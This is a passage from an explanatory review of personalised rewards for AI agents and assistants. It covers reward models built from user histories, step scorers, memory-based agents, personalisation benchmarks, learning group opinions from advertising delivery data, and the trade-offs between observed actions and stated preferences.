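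Rejecting a step in advance matters most when the agent can't undo it. In Cursor's simplified reward, a rejected code suggestion scores only −0.25, because the developer carries on typing. A wrong purchase can be far worse. Suppose the right shoes score 1, the wrong ones score −3 because the shop takes no returns, and asking the user first subtracts 0.2 but always identifies the right pair. Asking then scores 0.8. Buying without asking scores p − 3(1 − p) on average, where p is the probability that the agent has chosen the right pair, so it is better only if p is above 0.95. If the user could return the shoes at a loss of 0.5, the threshold would fall to about 0.87.

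### From a user's history to a score

*From Correctness to Preference* trains a reward model on users' past interactions with items, such as products, and uses it to score agent actions. The model represents each user and item as a vector, a list of numbers. Training moves a user's vector towards those of the items they choose.

The model first encodes several parts of the user's written profile and combines them into one vector. This vector is meant to help with new users, who have little history, but the paper's formulas don't show how it enters the final score.

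A graph records the history by linking users to the items they have interacted with. A method called LightGCN repeatedly updates each user's vector from the vectors of their items, and each item's vector from those of its users. It then averages the results of all the rounds. Two people who bought the same tent end up with more similar vectors, as do a tent and a sleeping bag that the same people bought.

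People also buy things because they are popular, so the model derives an "interest" vector and a "conformity" vector from each user's history and recombines them with learned weights. The interest vector is supposed to learn more from unpopular items and the conformity vector more from popular ones. In the loss as printed, however, the popularity term is an added constant, which has no effect on training. This leaves little to distinguish the two vectors except their starting values and a penalty for being too similar. The paper acknowledges that having two branches doesn't guarantee that interest and conformity are truly separated.

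An agent action, such as "order the canvas trail shoes", has no purchase history of its own. The model finds the known items whose descriptions are most similar to it and averages their vectors, with weights proportional to exp(similarity / 0.1). If the two nearest items have similarities of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The model mixes this average half and half with a vector computed directly from the action's text. The score is then

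r(u, a) = û · â

where û and â are the user's vector and the action's vector, both scaled to length 1. The score is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

This works best for actions that resemble known items. A message to a landlord may not resemble any of them, but because the weights add up to 1, the nearest products still determine half of its position.

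### Learning from what users did not choose

A purchase log shows what people chose but rarely what they rejected. The reward model deals with this by using a loss from Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), a method that Rendle and colleagues developed for recommender systems. BPR pairs an item i that the user chose with an item j that they did not, and minimises

−log σ(u · i − u · j)

This is the Bradley-Terry loss from the first section, with a recorded choice in place of a stated preference. Suppose the canvas shoes a user bought score 1.2 and a leather pair scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.17.

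BPR treats the leather shoes as less preferred even if the user never saw them. This is the same error as in the second section, where the long answer was below the edge of the screen.

### Combining fit with task quality

During training, the agent makes several attempts at each request. Every attempt gets one reward for general quality and another for fit to the user, which combines the score above with a language model's evaluation. The training method, PARPO, converts each reward into an advantage, a number that is positive for attempts it should encourage and negative for those it should discourage:

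- Quality advantage = (quality reward − average of the current attempts) / their standard deviation
- Fit advantage = (fit reward − b) / standard deviation of this user's past fit rewards

The baseline b is the average fit of the current attempts or the user's running average minus a margin, whichever is larger. Suppose a user's fit rewards average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the margin is 0.1. Two attempts at her order get fit rewards of 0.2 and 0.4. If they were compared only with each other, the better one would get a positive advantage, although both are poor by her standards. Her average minus the margin makes b 0.5, so after dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are −3 and −1, and training discourages both attempts. Taking the larger number stops the baseline from falling too low, although the paper says the rule stops it from rising too far above the user's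 average.

PARPO adds the two advantages with fixed weights and applies the total to everything the agent wrote during the attempt. The payment gets the same credit as the search before it, so this is a whole-task reward, even though the reward model can score a single action.

### What the personalised reward added

The main tests used ETAPP, a benchmark of everyday tasks for 16 user personas. A language model scored each attempt from 0 to 5 for procedure, personal fit and proactivity, and the overall score rescales their sum to lie between 0 and 1. With the small model Qwen3-4B as the agent, the full method scored 0.771 and the best competing method 0.741. With Qwen3-8B, the scores were 0.833 and 0.779. The researchers also removed parts of the 4B system:

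| Version | Overall score | Personal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.771 | 4.23 |
| Without the neural reward model | 0.760 | 4.00 |
| Without the interest vector | 0.719 | 3.85 |
| Without the conformity vector | 0.721 | 3.72 |
| Without any personalised reward | 0.721 | 3.75 |
| Without the memory of past skills | 0.701 | 3.66 |

Removing all personalised rewards lowered the overall score by 0.050, but removing the neural reward model alone lowered it by only 0.010. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on the vectors learned from users' histories. Strangely, removing either the interest or the conformity vector did more harm than removing the whole neural model. Perhaps neither works well without the other, or some of these differences may be variation between training runs.

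A second benchmark used data about merchants on the Chinese wholesale site 1688. The trained 4B agent's reports scored 3.38 out of 4 for basing claims on real evidence and 2.90 for matching the merchant's profile. GPT-4o, without this training, matched the profile much better, scoring 3.89, but scored only 1.00 for evidence.

Fifteen human experts also rated answers to 20 ETAPP tasks without knowing which system had written them. They gave the method the highest average rating, and its lead was largest on relevance to the user. However, the experts were judging on behalf of personas.

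### Relevant steps and correct steps

*IntentScore* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores individual steps for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The "intent" in the name is the agent's own reason for a step, such as pressing Enter to save a file. The model has no representation of the individual user, so it would score a step the same way for two people who asked for running shoes in the same words and saw the same screen.

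The agent proposes three candidate actions at each step. One network encodes the screen, the task and the previous three steps as a vector s. Another encodes each candidate and the reason for it as a vector a. The score is f(s, a) = s · a / τ, where τ is a learned scale, and the agent normally takes the candidate with the highest score. Chen and colleagues trained the model on 398,828 recorded steps from Windows, Mac and Ubuntu, using labels that mark steps as correct or incorrect.

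Training combines two losses. The relevance loss teaches the model to match each screen with the action that somebody took there, out of a batch of 1,024 actions:

−log [exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, aⱼ)]

A mirror-image term matches each action with its screen. The correctness loss compares a correct action a⁺ with a wrong one a⁻ for the same screen:

max(0, m − f(s, a⁺) + f(s, a⁻))

The final model uses a margin m of 0.2. If the correct action scores 0.50 and the wrong one 0.45, the loss is 0.15. The loss is zero once the correct action scores at least 0.2 higher. The wrong actions are either labelled mistakes or steps from just before or after the correct one, which are often plausible but come at the wrong time.

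Relevance alone doesn't identify the correct action, because many wrong actions are also relevant. When a program asks whether to save a file, "Save" and "Cancel" are both relevant. The average scores of correct and incorrect actions differed by only 0.005 with the relevance loss alone and by 0.008 with the correctness loss alone. The second difference was small because the correctness loss compares actions on the same screen, which doesn't make scores comparable between screens. Using both losses raised the difference to 0.046.

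Chen and colleagues conclude that relevance alone doesn't give a useful reward, but their other results are less negative. The relevance-only model still ranked the correct action above a labelled mistake in 91.7 per cent of test pairs, compared with 93.5 per cent for the same model trained with both losses. It also helped a working agent, as the table shows. The test was OSWorld, a set of 361 computer tasks that were not in the training data:

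| How the agent chose among its candidates | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Default choice | 45.2% |
| At random | 44.2% |
| A language model judging its own candidates | 45.8% |
| Relevance-only model | 48.0% |
| IntentScore | 52.1% |

The gain of 6.9 percentage points over the default is about 25 tasks, much smaller than one might expect from IntentScore's 97.5 per cent accuracy on recorded pairs. In a third of the steps, the agent's candidates were effectively identical, so there was nothing to choose between. The model also can't help when every candidate is wrong.

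Choosing before acting makes sense when a step can't be undone. But the correctness loss uses the same margin for every mistake, so opening the wrong menu counts as much as permanently deleting a file.

### Asking first and remembering the answer

While these two methods train a scorer, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, give the agent a memory of short written notes about each user. Their method, PAHF, has three steps:

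1. The agent looks for relevant notes. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, it asks a question and saves the answer.
2. It acts on the request, the notes and any answer.
3. If the user corrects it, it adds a note or rewrites an old one.

In one example, an agent asks Kate what she likes to drink and notes that it is Coke. Later it brings her Coke when she is sleepy, and she explains that she prefers tea at such times. The agent notes this too, but needs another correction when her taste changes to coffee. It has no reason to ask before either correction, because its notes seem to contain the answer.

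Liang and colleagues prove that questions and corrections prevent different mistakes. If each question has m possible answers that divide the possibilities evenly, asking k questions reduces the chance of error on an ambiguous request to at most 1/mᵏ. On other requests, each change of preference causes at most one mistake before the user corrects it. If an agent handles 1,000 requests, 200 of them ambiguous, and the user's preferences change three times, then asking one four-way question per ambiguous request should limit the agent to about 53 mistakes on average. The proof assumes that users answer truthfully and that one correction is enough until the next change.

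The experiments covered household tasks for a simulated robot, with 40 simulated users, and online shopping, with 20. In the shopping tasks the agent chose one of three products or none, so guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time. The agent learned each user's preferences and took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let it learn again and gave it another test. The table shows success rates in per cent:

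| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

Corrections accounted for most of the improvement. In the household test after the change, adding questions raised success by only 0.5 points, which is within the margin of error. With questions alone, the agent did worse there than with no memory, because it relied on its outdated notes and stopped asking.

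These tests understate the value of questions because they measure only what the agent remembered. Agents that could ask questions made fewer mistakes from the start of the first round of learning. An agent that learns only from corrections has to order the leather shoes before it finds out that the user won't wear them.

The simulated users gave clean feedback, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF has no way to handle inconsistent or mistaken answers. A written memory is easy to inspect, and a user could delete a wrong note. Unlike a trained scorer, though, the memory doesn't provide a number for ranking two products that its notes don't mention.

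### Benchmarks of personalised agents

In PAHF, users tell the agent what they want. Several benchmarks from 2026 instead require agents to infer it from the user's earlier behaviour. The user vectors in *From Correctness to Preference* are meant for the same kind of inference.

*AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) contains 480 tasks on simulated shopping, forum and map sites. For example, an agent might have to work out from past sessions that the user cycles, then estimate a journey time. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,648 real shopping sessions. The agent sees a shopper's vague early search and about 14 products the shopper had viewed, and has to pick the one the shopper bought. *AgenticShop* (2026) also draws on real purchase histories and reviews, but scores the agent's selection against a checklist of the user's requirements.

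Each row below compares the same language model with and without the user's history:

| Benchmark | Source of the history | Model | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AdaptArena* | A model playing 10 personas | Gemini-3-Pro | 7.7% | 15.6% |
| *PersonaTrail*, one website | A model playing 100 personas | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 62.7% |
| *PersonaTrail*, two or three websites | A model playing 100 personas | GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 26.4% |
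| *APeB*, vague search | Real shoppers | GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 26.4% |

The with-history figures in the first three rows are the best any tested model achieved by inferring preferences from past sessions. On the fourth, GPT-5.2 with more reasoning reached 26.9 per cent. Newer models may do better on all of them.

The main difficulty in *AdaptArena* was inferring the preference. When the researchers told Gemini-3-Pro the relevant preference, it completed 82.9 per cent of tasks. Two people who looked at a sample of the histories identified the preference about 86 per cent of the time, so the histories did contain the information. The agents' retrieval system found the relevant session for 72 per cent of tasks, but the agents' behaviour matched the preference in only 23 to 30 per cent. All six agents used the same small model, GPT-5-nano, to extract preferences, so a better extractor might raise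 the scores considerably.

Even when Gemini-3-Pro's behaviour matched the user's preference, it completed the task only 47 per cent of the time. Other attempts failed because it clicked unsuccessfully, got stuck in loops or didn't stop when it had finished. *AdaptArena* therefore gives developers a reason to score both fit with the user's preference and correct execution.

The higher scores in *PersonaTrail* came from a memory that keeps summaries of individual sessions separate from notes on recurring preferences. The histories were also unusually consistent, because the simulated users repeated each preference in several sessions and never changed it.

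Real shoppers were harder to predict. GPT-5.2 picked the purchased product 95.9 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 25.6 per cent when they were products the shopper had also viewed. The second figure includes a gain of less than two points from reading 60 records of the shopper's history. Even a perfect model of the shopper's tastes might miss some purchases, because purchases also depended on what the platform displayed and had in stock.

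UniSAR, a conventional recommender that Yang, Chen and colleagues trained on purchase histories, improved much more with the same kind of information. Its accuracy rose from 14.1 to 25.9 per cent, about level with the language models. It was worse at interpreting the searches but made better use of the histories. This is some evidence for training a scorer on users' actions instead of giving a language model the log as input.

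## Learning a group's opinions from its behaviour

The shopping histories in the previous section came from individuals, but *ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses the behaviour of whole groups, such as Texans or women aged 25 to 34, to teach language models what those groups think. It fine-tunes the models on advertising data, without training a reward model, and tests how closely their answers to survey questions match the public's.

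Surveys are getting harder to run. *Align Via Actions*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that response rates to the Pew Research Center's surveys fell from 43 per cent in the 1990s to below 4 per cent in 2024. Meanwhile, advertising platforms record behaviour all the time.

### From advertisements to training examples

The data come from Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other platforms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected 1,474,367 advertisements from 122,636 advertisers, along with each advertisement's dates, spending, number of times shown, and audience by state, age and gender. According to Meta's *Ad Library Tools*, the archive gives details such as spending and reach outside the EU only for advertisements about social issues, elections or politics. Companies such as DoorDash and Nissan also appear in the dataset.

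California gets more impressions than Utah partly because more people live there. To correct for this, Bhattacharyya and colleagues divide each group's share of the impressions by its share of the population in the 2020 census. For example, a state with 12 per cent of the population and 16 per cent of the impressions would have a ratio of 1.33. A state with 1 per cent of the population and 1.5 per cent of the impressions would rank higher, with a ratio of 1.5. They interpret this ranking as showing which groups are "genuinely more interested".

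They turn the advertisements into more than 50 million training examples, using four kinds of task:

- Targeted advertisement generation: write an advertisement for a given audience, advertiser, budget and set of keywords.
- Target audience prediction: name the gender, age group or state with which an advertisement did best.
- Transcreation: rewrite an advertisement that did well with one group so that it suits another.
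- Transsuasion: rewrite a weak advertisement as one that got more engagement from the same audience, or a bigger budget.

The rewriting tasks use pairs of similar advertisements from the same advertiser, and some pairs contain little information about the audience. In one example, a DoorDash advertisement for a sushi restaurant in Miami does badly with people aged 25 to 34, and the "better" version has almost the same wording but names a different restaurant, in San Francisco.

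### Similar audiences and similar opinions

Before training any models, Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked whether groups that behave alike also hold similar opinions. They counted two states as behaving alike if the same advertisements ranked high in both, and they compared opinions by measuring how far apart two groups' answers to Pew questions were. The two kinds of similarity had a correlation of 0.87 across pairs of regions (0.83 in the earlier version) and 0.65 across pairs of age and gender groups.

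The regional correlation of 0.87 may depend on only six comparisons, because the earlier version's chart of opinions shows four regions, which make six pairs. With six independent pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.99, and these pairs are not independent because they share regions.

The correlation also doesn't show which behaviour goes with which opinion. If every American switched to the opposite answer on every question, the regions would be as similar to each other as before, and the correlation would still be 0.87. So the correlation can't show that people who see an advertisement for a cause tend to support it.

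### Scores on opinion surveys

The main test, OpinionQA-XL, has 14,554 questions from 119 Pew surveys. Its representativeness score compares the model's probabilities for the possible answers with the public's actual answers. For a question with N answers in order, the score is

1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the amount of probability that has to move to make the two distributions equal, multiplied by how many steps it moves. If 70 per cent of the public says yes to a yes-or-no question and the model gives yes a probability of 0.6, W is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. Steerability is a similar score for a model answering as a member of a particular group.

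The table shows scores multiplied by 100 and compares each ALPHA model with the chat model it started from. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model size | Representativeness, chat | Representativeness, ALPHA | Steerability, chat | Steerability, ALPHA | 2023 surveys, chat | 2023 surveys, ALPHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 83.61 | 85.15 | 79.09 | 81.95 | 82.97 | 84.42 |
| 8B | 83.93 | 85.16 | – | – | 83.65 | 84.89 |
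| 13B | 81.18 | 85.76 | 81.11 | 83.54 | 82.97 | 84.72 |
| 70B | 85.08 | 86.65 | 82.40 | 83.23 | 84.92 | 85.16 |

ALPHA did better in every comparison here, usually by one to three points, but it is still far from replacing a survey. On yes-or-no questions, a score of 85.15 would mean an average error of about 15 percentage points, while a random sample of 1,000 people has a standard error of at most 1.6 points. Real surveys have other errors, especially when few people respond, but Pew's answers are the standard for scoring the models in this test.

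The comparison also lacks a model trained on survey answers. ALPHA did better on opinions than the competing models trained on CultureBank, a collection of cultural descriptions from TikTok and Reddit, but that doesn't establish whether 50 million advertising examples are more useful than a few thousand survey questions.

The chat models don't seem to be a weak baseline here, since the 8B and 13B base models scored slightly lower on representativeness than their chat versions. This was a possible concern because *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites a finding that models with this kind of chat training predict opinions much worse than base models do.

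The 2023 surveys date from March to August, after the Llama models' original training data ended, so the chat models are unlikely to have memorised the results. But ALPHA's training data was newer and apparently runs up to June 2023, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues reserved advertisements published after that month for testing. Some of ALPHA's lead may therefore come from reading recent political advertisements, regardless of who saw them. The survey dates are also confusing, because the earlier version describes the same number of questions and surveys but says they end in November 2022.

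### Uneven results and inconsistent figures

The three larger ALPHA models did not improve on every benchmark, although the paper says they "consistently improve across all benchmarks". Its own table shows that the 8B model's skew on GlobalOpinionQA, which covers opinions in many countries, worsened from 1.59 to 1.89 (lower is better). The 8B model's CultureBank scores did not change, and the 13B and 70B models did slightly worse on the TikTok part of that test.

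Several figures in the text also differ from those in the table:

| Result | In the text | In the table |
|---|---|---|
| 7B gain in representativeness on OpinionQA-XL | 2.25 | 1.54 |
| 13B on GlobalOpinionQA, ALPHA against chat | 85.61 against 83.75 | 87.31 against 84.03 |
| 13B on CultureNLI, ALPHA against chat | 91.88 against 89.14 | 62.26 against 60.08 (US), 66.44 against 61.73 (India) |

2.25 is the gain on the older and smaller OpinionQA test, so it is probably a mix-up. The untrained 8B base model and ALPHA-7B also have the same two CultureBank scores, 92.39 and 95.87, which is harder to explain. These problems do not reverse the main result, but they are a reason for some caution about small differences between models.

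A more serious problem is that the models did not learn the behaviour very well. *Align Via Actions* reports how often they named the group with which an advertisement did best:

| Group to name | Chance | 7B, before and after training | 13B, before and after | 70B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 2.0% | 11.0%, 5.9% | 8.8%, 8.2% | 10.5%, 5.9% |
| Age group | 14.3% | 22.5%, 23.8% | 20.9%, 24.1% | 19.1%, 23.0% |
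| Gender | 50.0% | 47.9%, 58.9% | 45.0%, 63.4% | 56.7%, 62.0% |

Training made the models better at predicting opinions by gender and, to a lesser extent, by age, but worse at predicting them by state. Behaviour and opinion were more strongly correlated for regions, so models that had learned opinions through behaviour would probably have done well there. They may have learned more from the wording of the advertisements, many of which are about political issues. Training another model on the same advertisements with the audiences shuffled would test this. The paper's ablation instead compares the training tasks with one another.

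### Who gets to see an advertisement

The paper's introduction mentions likes, shares and comments, but the data it describes are records of impressions. An impression means only that Meta showed somebody an advertisement. It isn't a user action in the sense of the first section, because the user may have done nothing.

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) lists three possible reasons for a lopsided audience: the advertiser's targeting, the platform's optimisation and the advertiser's objective, such as reaching many people or getting clicks. The platform's part works through an auction for each opportunity to show an advertisement. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

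total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

Suppose an advertiser bids 10 for a click, and Meta estimates that 2 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women will click. Adding a quality score of 0.05 makes the advertisement worth 0.25 for a man and 0.15 for a woman. If a rival advertisement is worth 0.20 for everybody, only men see the first one. Women were half as likely to click, but the Ad Library would show an audience with no women, and adjusting for population can't correct this.

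An advertiser's budget alone can change who sees an advertisement. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran identical advertisements with different daily budgets. The audience was more than 55 per cent male with very low budgets and less than 45 per cent male with high ones. They tested whether the higher cost of reaching women could explain an earlier finding that advertisements reached mostly men even though women clicked more often. In such a case, ALPHA's method would rank men as the more interested group, although the clicks suggest the opposite.

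The same experiments showed that Facebook predicted interest before users had a chance to show any. The researchers made pictures so transparent that people saw only a white square. Advertisements with stereotypically masculine pictures still reached more men. When the audience was the whole United States, men made up about 60 per cent of the people shown these advertisements, compared with 45 per cent for those with feminine pictures. When the researchers swapped the pictures in two running advertisements, the gender split reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men or women clicked.

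Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in *Ad Delivery Algorithms* when they ran political advertisements with identical targeting. Registered Democrats made up over 65 per cent of the audience for Democratic content, under 40 per cent for Republican content and 47 per cent for neutral content. The skew persisted when every user saw the same neutral advertisement and only Facebook's software received a candidate's web page.

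Those experiments are old, but newer data also show large differences in delivery. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examines 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared campaigns. In 22 per cent of the comparisons of audience characteristics, the difference exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. The researchers, most of whom work for Meta, describe these differences as intended, since the system tries to find the right audience for each campaign. The campaigns could also differ in targeting and budget.

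In *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) studied over 110,000 advertisements from the 2024 European elections, none of them targeted by gender. After they accounted for content, age targeting and country, populist parties' audiences were still about three percentage points more male than other parties'. The study is observational, so greater interest among men could explain some of the difference.

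Meta now adjusts bids for housing, employment and credit advertisements to bring the audience closer to the population the advertiser selected. A job advertisement may therefore reach a balanced audience because of this adjustment, even if men and women differ in their interest in the job.

Researchers could remove some of these effects. Meta offers approved researchers a dataset of advertisers' targeting choices for political and social advertisements since August 2020. Bhattacharyya and colleagues could have used it to select broadly targeted advertisements, but they don't mention doing so. Separating interest from the platform's predictions would be harder and would probably require data on clicks as well as impressions.

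Meta bases its predictions partly on how people have behaved, so a language model trained on delivery data may indirectly learn some real preferences. It may also learn the platform's stereotypes. In the first set of 2019 experiments, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was up to 90 per cent male, although the targeting was the same as for the other jobs.

### From a group to one of its members

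Suppose the data did record clicks, and that regions with more clicks on an advertisement for a carbon tax also had more supporters of the tax. It still wouldn't follow that a person who clicks is likely to support it. Here is an invented example with 100 people in each region:

| Region | People who clicked | Supporters of the tax | Supporters among those who clicked | Supporters among the rest |
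|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 40 | 4 of 20 | 36 of 80 |
| Centre | 30 | 50 | 6 of 30 | 44 of 70 |
| South | 40 | 60 | 8 of 40 | 52 of 60 |

Across the regions, the correlation between clicks and support is 1. But within every region, only 20 per cent of the people who clicked support the tax, perhaps because most of them wanted to argue in the comments. An assistant that treated clicks as support would be wrong about the other 80 per cent. The regional totals can't reveal this error, because they don't show which people both clicked and supported the tax.

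Like PCogAlign's role sets, a group average can't show how one person differs from the group. For example, 40 per cent of people in the South don't support the tax. For personalised alignment, a model like ALPHA could at most give the assistant a starting estimate to revise as it learns about the user.

Psychologists have long measured how well attitudes predict what individuals do. Allan Wicker's 1969 review, *Attitudes versus Actions*, found that the correlation was rarely above 0.3 and often close to zero. Later reviews found stronger correlations, averaging 0.38 in Stephen Kraus's 1995 meta-analysis of 88 studies and about 0.5 in a 2006 meta-analysis by Laura Glasman and Dolores Albarracín. If half of a population holds an attitude and half performs the matching action, a correlation of 0.38 means that attitude and action agree for 69 per cent of people. They agree for 75 per cent if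 the correlation is 0.5, and for 50 per cent if there is no correlation.

In 1974, Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen found that attitudes to religion predicted single religious acts poorly but predicted an index of 100 such acts much better. Any one act has many causes besides attitude, such as being busy that day, and these tend to average out over many acts. This helps explain how ALPHA, by pooling over a million advertisements, could find a high correlation between regions even if one person's response to one advertisement is weak evidence of their opinions.

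Bhattacharyya and colleagues support their premise with a 1981 chapter by Russell Fazio and Mark Zanna, but that chapter is about how attitudes predict behaviour better when people have formed them through direct experience of the thing they are judging. Glasman and Albarracín's meta-analysis confirmed this pattern. Scrolling past an advertisement provides very little such experience. A log of one person's clicks would be closer to what these psychologists studied, though it would still depend on what the platform had shown that person.

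## Action-based and preference-based feedback compared

Developers of a personalised reward model can ask users what they prefer, as a survey does, or record what they do. The two approaches have nearly opposite strengths:

| | Comparing two answers | Observed action |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the user | Interrupts the task | Nothing extra |
| Volume | Usually low | High |
| Meaning of one data point | Fairly clear | Often ambiguous |
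| Answers covered | Two for the same request | Usually one |
| New user | Can answer questions at once | Has to use the system first |
| Time to reflect | Some | Often little |
| Awareness of data collection | The question makes it obvious | The user may not notice |

### Cost, volume and meaning

Researchers can afford to pay people for stated preferences. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 participants from the PRISM dataset back after two years. They paid £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes and collected more than 67,000 judgements, which cost about 8 pence each in pay.

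In everyday use, people seldom volunteer judgements. In 40,000 sessions with AI assistants, *UXBench* (2026) counted 65 clicks on the dislike button, compared with 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. But someone who repeats a request may just want a second version, and *UXBench* describes such signals as inherently ambiguous.

The absence of an action is even harder to interpret. Suppose a user has a 60 per cent chance of liking an answer, and users copy a tenth of the answers they like and none of the others. A user who copies the answer must like it, but if the user doesn't copy it, the chance that they like it falls only to 57 per cent.

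Users' actions often don't match their stated preferences. Participants in *PRISM-X* talked to four models side by side, then rated them and said how much they would pay for each. The model they rated highest was also the one they would pay most for 72 per cent of the time. Measures of behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first and how much they wrote, matched their stated preferences only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent by chance. This may understate the value of behaviour in ordinary use, because participants had to talk to all four models. Their stated preferences weren't fully consistent either, as they ranked their highest-rated model first in only 69 per cent of cases.

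Asking other people to judge for the user doesn't solve the problem. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) studied assistants that guide people through recipes and home repairs. Three annotators who read the transcripts mostly agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.70) but not with the users' own ratings (0.24). Some behaviour was also only weakly correlated with the ratings, such as extra turns at the greeting stage (−0.16) and slow replies (−0.06). Finishing the task was a better sign, with an average rating of 4.17 out of 5 from users who did.

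### Answers the user never saw

A comparison records how one person judges two answers to the same request. An action usually follows a single answer, so the log doesn't show what the user would have done after a different one.

This matters because some requests lead to more action than others. Suppose a user copies answer y to request x with probability σ(b(x) + q(x, y)), where q is how good the answer is for this user and b is how often people copy answers to that kind of request. Let b be 1 for code and −2 for personal advice. The user then copies adequate code (q = 0) with probability 0.73 and excellent advice (q = 1) with probability 0.27. A reward model trained to predict copying would score the adequate code higher. In a comparison of two answers to the same request, b(x) cancels:

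P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(q(x, y₁) − q(x, y₂))

A reward model that takes the request as input can learn b(x) from the log. But to rank two answers to that request, it needs records of different answers to similar requests. If an assistant always answers medical questions at length, its log can't show whether users would have liked short answers better.

Developers can fill this gap by varying the answers at random. If users copy 30 per cent of the short answers and 25 per cent of the long ones, the short ones do better on average. But each user saw only one version of each answer, so finding out which length a particular person prefers takes many similar requests, whereas asking that person to compare a short answer with a long one gives some direct evidence after a single request.

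Comparisons are also limited, because both answers usually come from the assistant. If neither is what the user wanted, choosing between them doesn't show what the user did want. An edit can show this, because the user writes the better version.

### Fitting a new user from a few comparisons

A new user has no log of actions but can answer questions straight away. A few answers may be enough to personalise the reward model if it already captures the main ways people's preferences differ.

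Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use the reward factorisation described in the first section:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

where φ(x, y) is a list of features of the answer and w_u is the list of weights that user u gives them. The model learns the features from many people's comparisons. For a new user, developers freeze φ and fit only w_u. With the Bradley-Terry formula, this is ordinary logistic regression. Barreto and colleagues argue that it takes only a few examples.

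They also prove a limit on how much a reward model's average loss on the training data can differ from its loss across all users. Suppose m raters each give n comparisons, and the loss always lies between 0 and 1. For any fixed reward model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

(1 / 3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

Here A is the average variance of the loss within one rater's comparisons, and B is the variance between raters' average losses. More comparisons per rater reduce A/n but leave B unchanged. Suppose A is 0.04, B is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, and the developers can collect 10,000 comparisons. If 100 raters give 100 comparisons each, the limit is 0.043. If 10,000 raters give one each, it is 0.006. One comparison isn't enough to learn a rater's weights, so the second design isn't practical, but the result still favours recruiting many raters.

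*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same linear form in a method called PReF, which also chooses the questions. After each answer, PReF looks for the pair of responses whose outcome is most uncertain, given the current information about the user's weights. If earlier answers have settled how much the user cares about length but not about formality, the next pair should differ in formality.

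PReF needs 10 to 20 questions to estimate a new user's weights. With simulated users, five answers were enough to beat a shared reward model. In a test with real people, the personalised responses won 67 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4o's default ones.

The learned features may have no obvious meaning, so a developer may be unable to tell a user what a given weight stands for. For any invertible matrix R, replacing φ with Rφ and adjusting the weights to match leaves every reward unchanged, which means the data can't determine which set of features is the natural one.

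Results from ordinary conversations are less encouraging. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people in PRISM. It found stable differences in how much people valued features such as length. But when each person's weights were estimated from two halves of their conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Personal information improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's preferences together improved it by 1.11. Participants had a median of six conversations, on topics they had largely chosen themselves. PReF's questions are more informative by design, which may explain part of the difference.

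Kirk and colleagues also found that a model trained on pooled preferences achieved most of the improvement of a personalised one. Participants saw one response from each of four models and chose a favourite. They chose the model trained on their own past ratings 31.8 per cent of the time, the one trained on everyone's ratings 28.5 per cent, and the original model 22.0 per cent. After longer conversations, participants rated the personalised model an average of 5.8 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale, and the pooled model 4.3 points higher.

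### Describing the user in words

A written description of the user can replace the list of weights. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called PLUS. One model writes a summary of the user's preferences, characteristics and past conversations, and a reward model uses the summary to predict which response the user will prefer. The two models train together, and reinforcement learning teaches the first to write more useful summaries.

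PLUS improved reward-model accuracy by 11 to 77 per cent compared with a shared Bradley-Terry model. With new users and topics, it improved on the best earlier personalised method by 25 per cent. When Nam and colleagues gave the summaries to GPT-4o without training it further, its responses won 72 per cent of comparisons with its default responses. Users can read and correct such a summary, which is hard to do with a list of unnamed weights.

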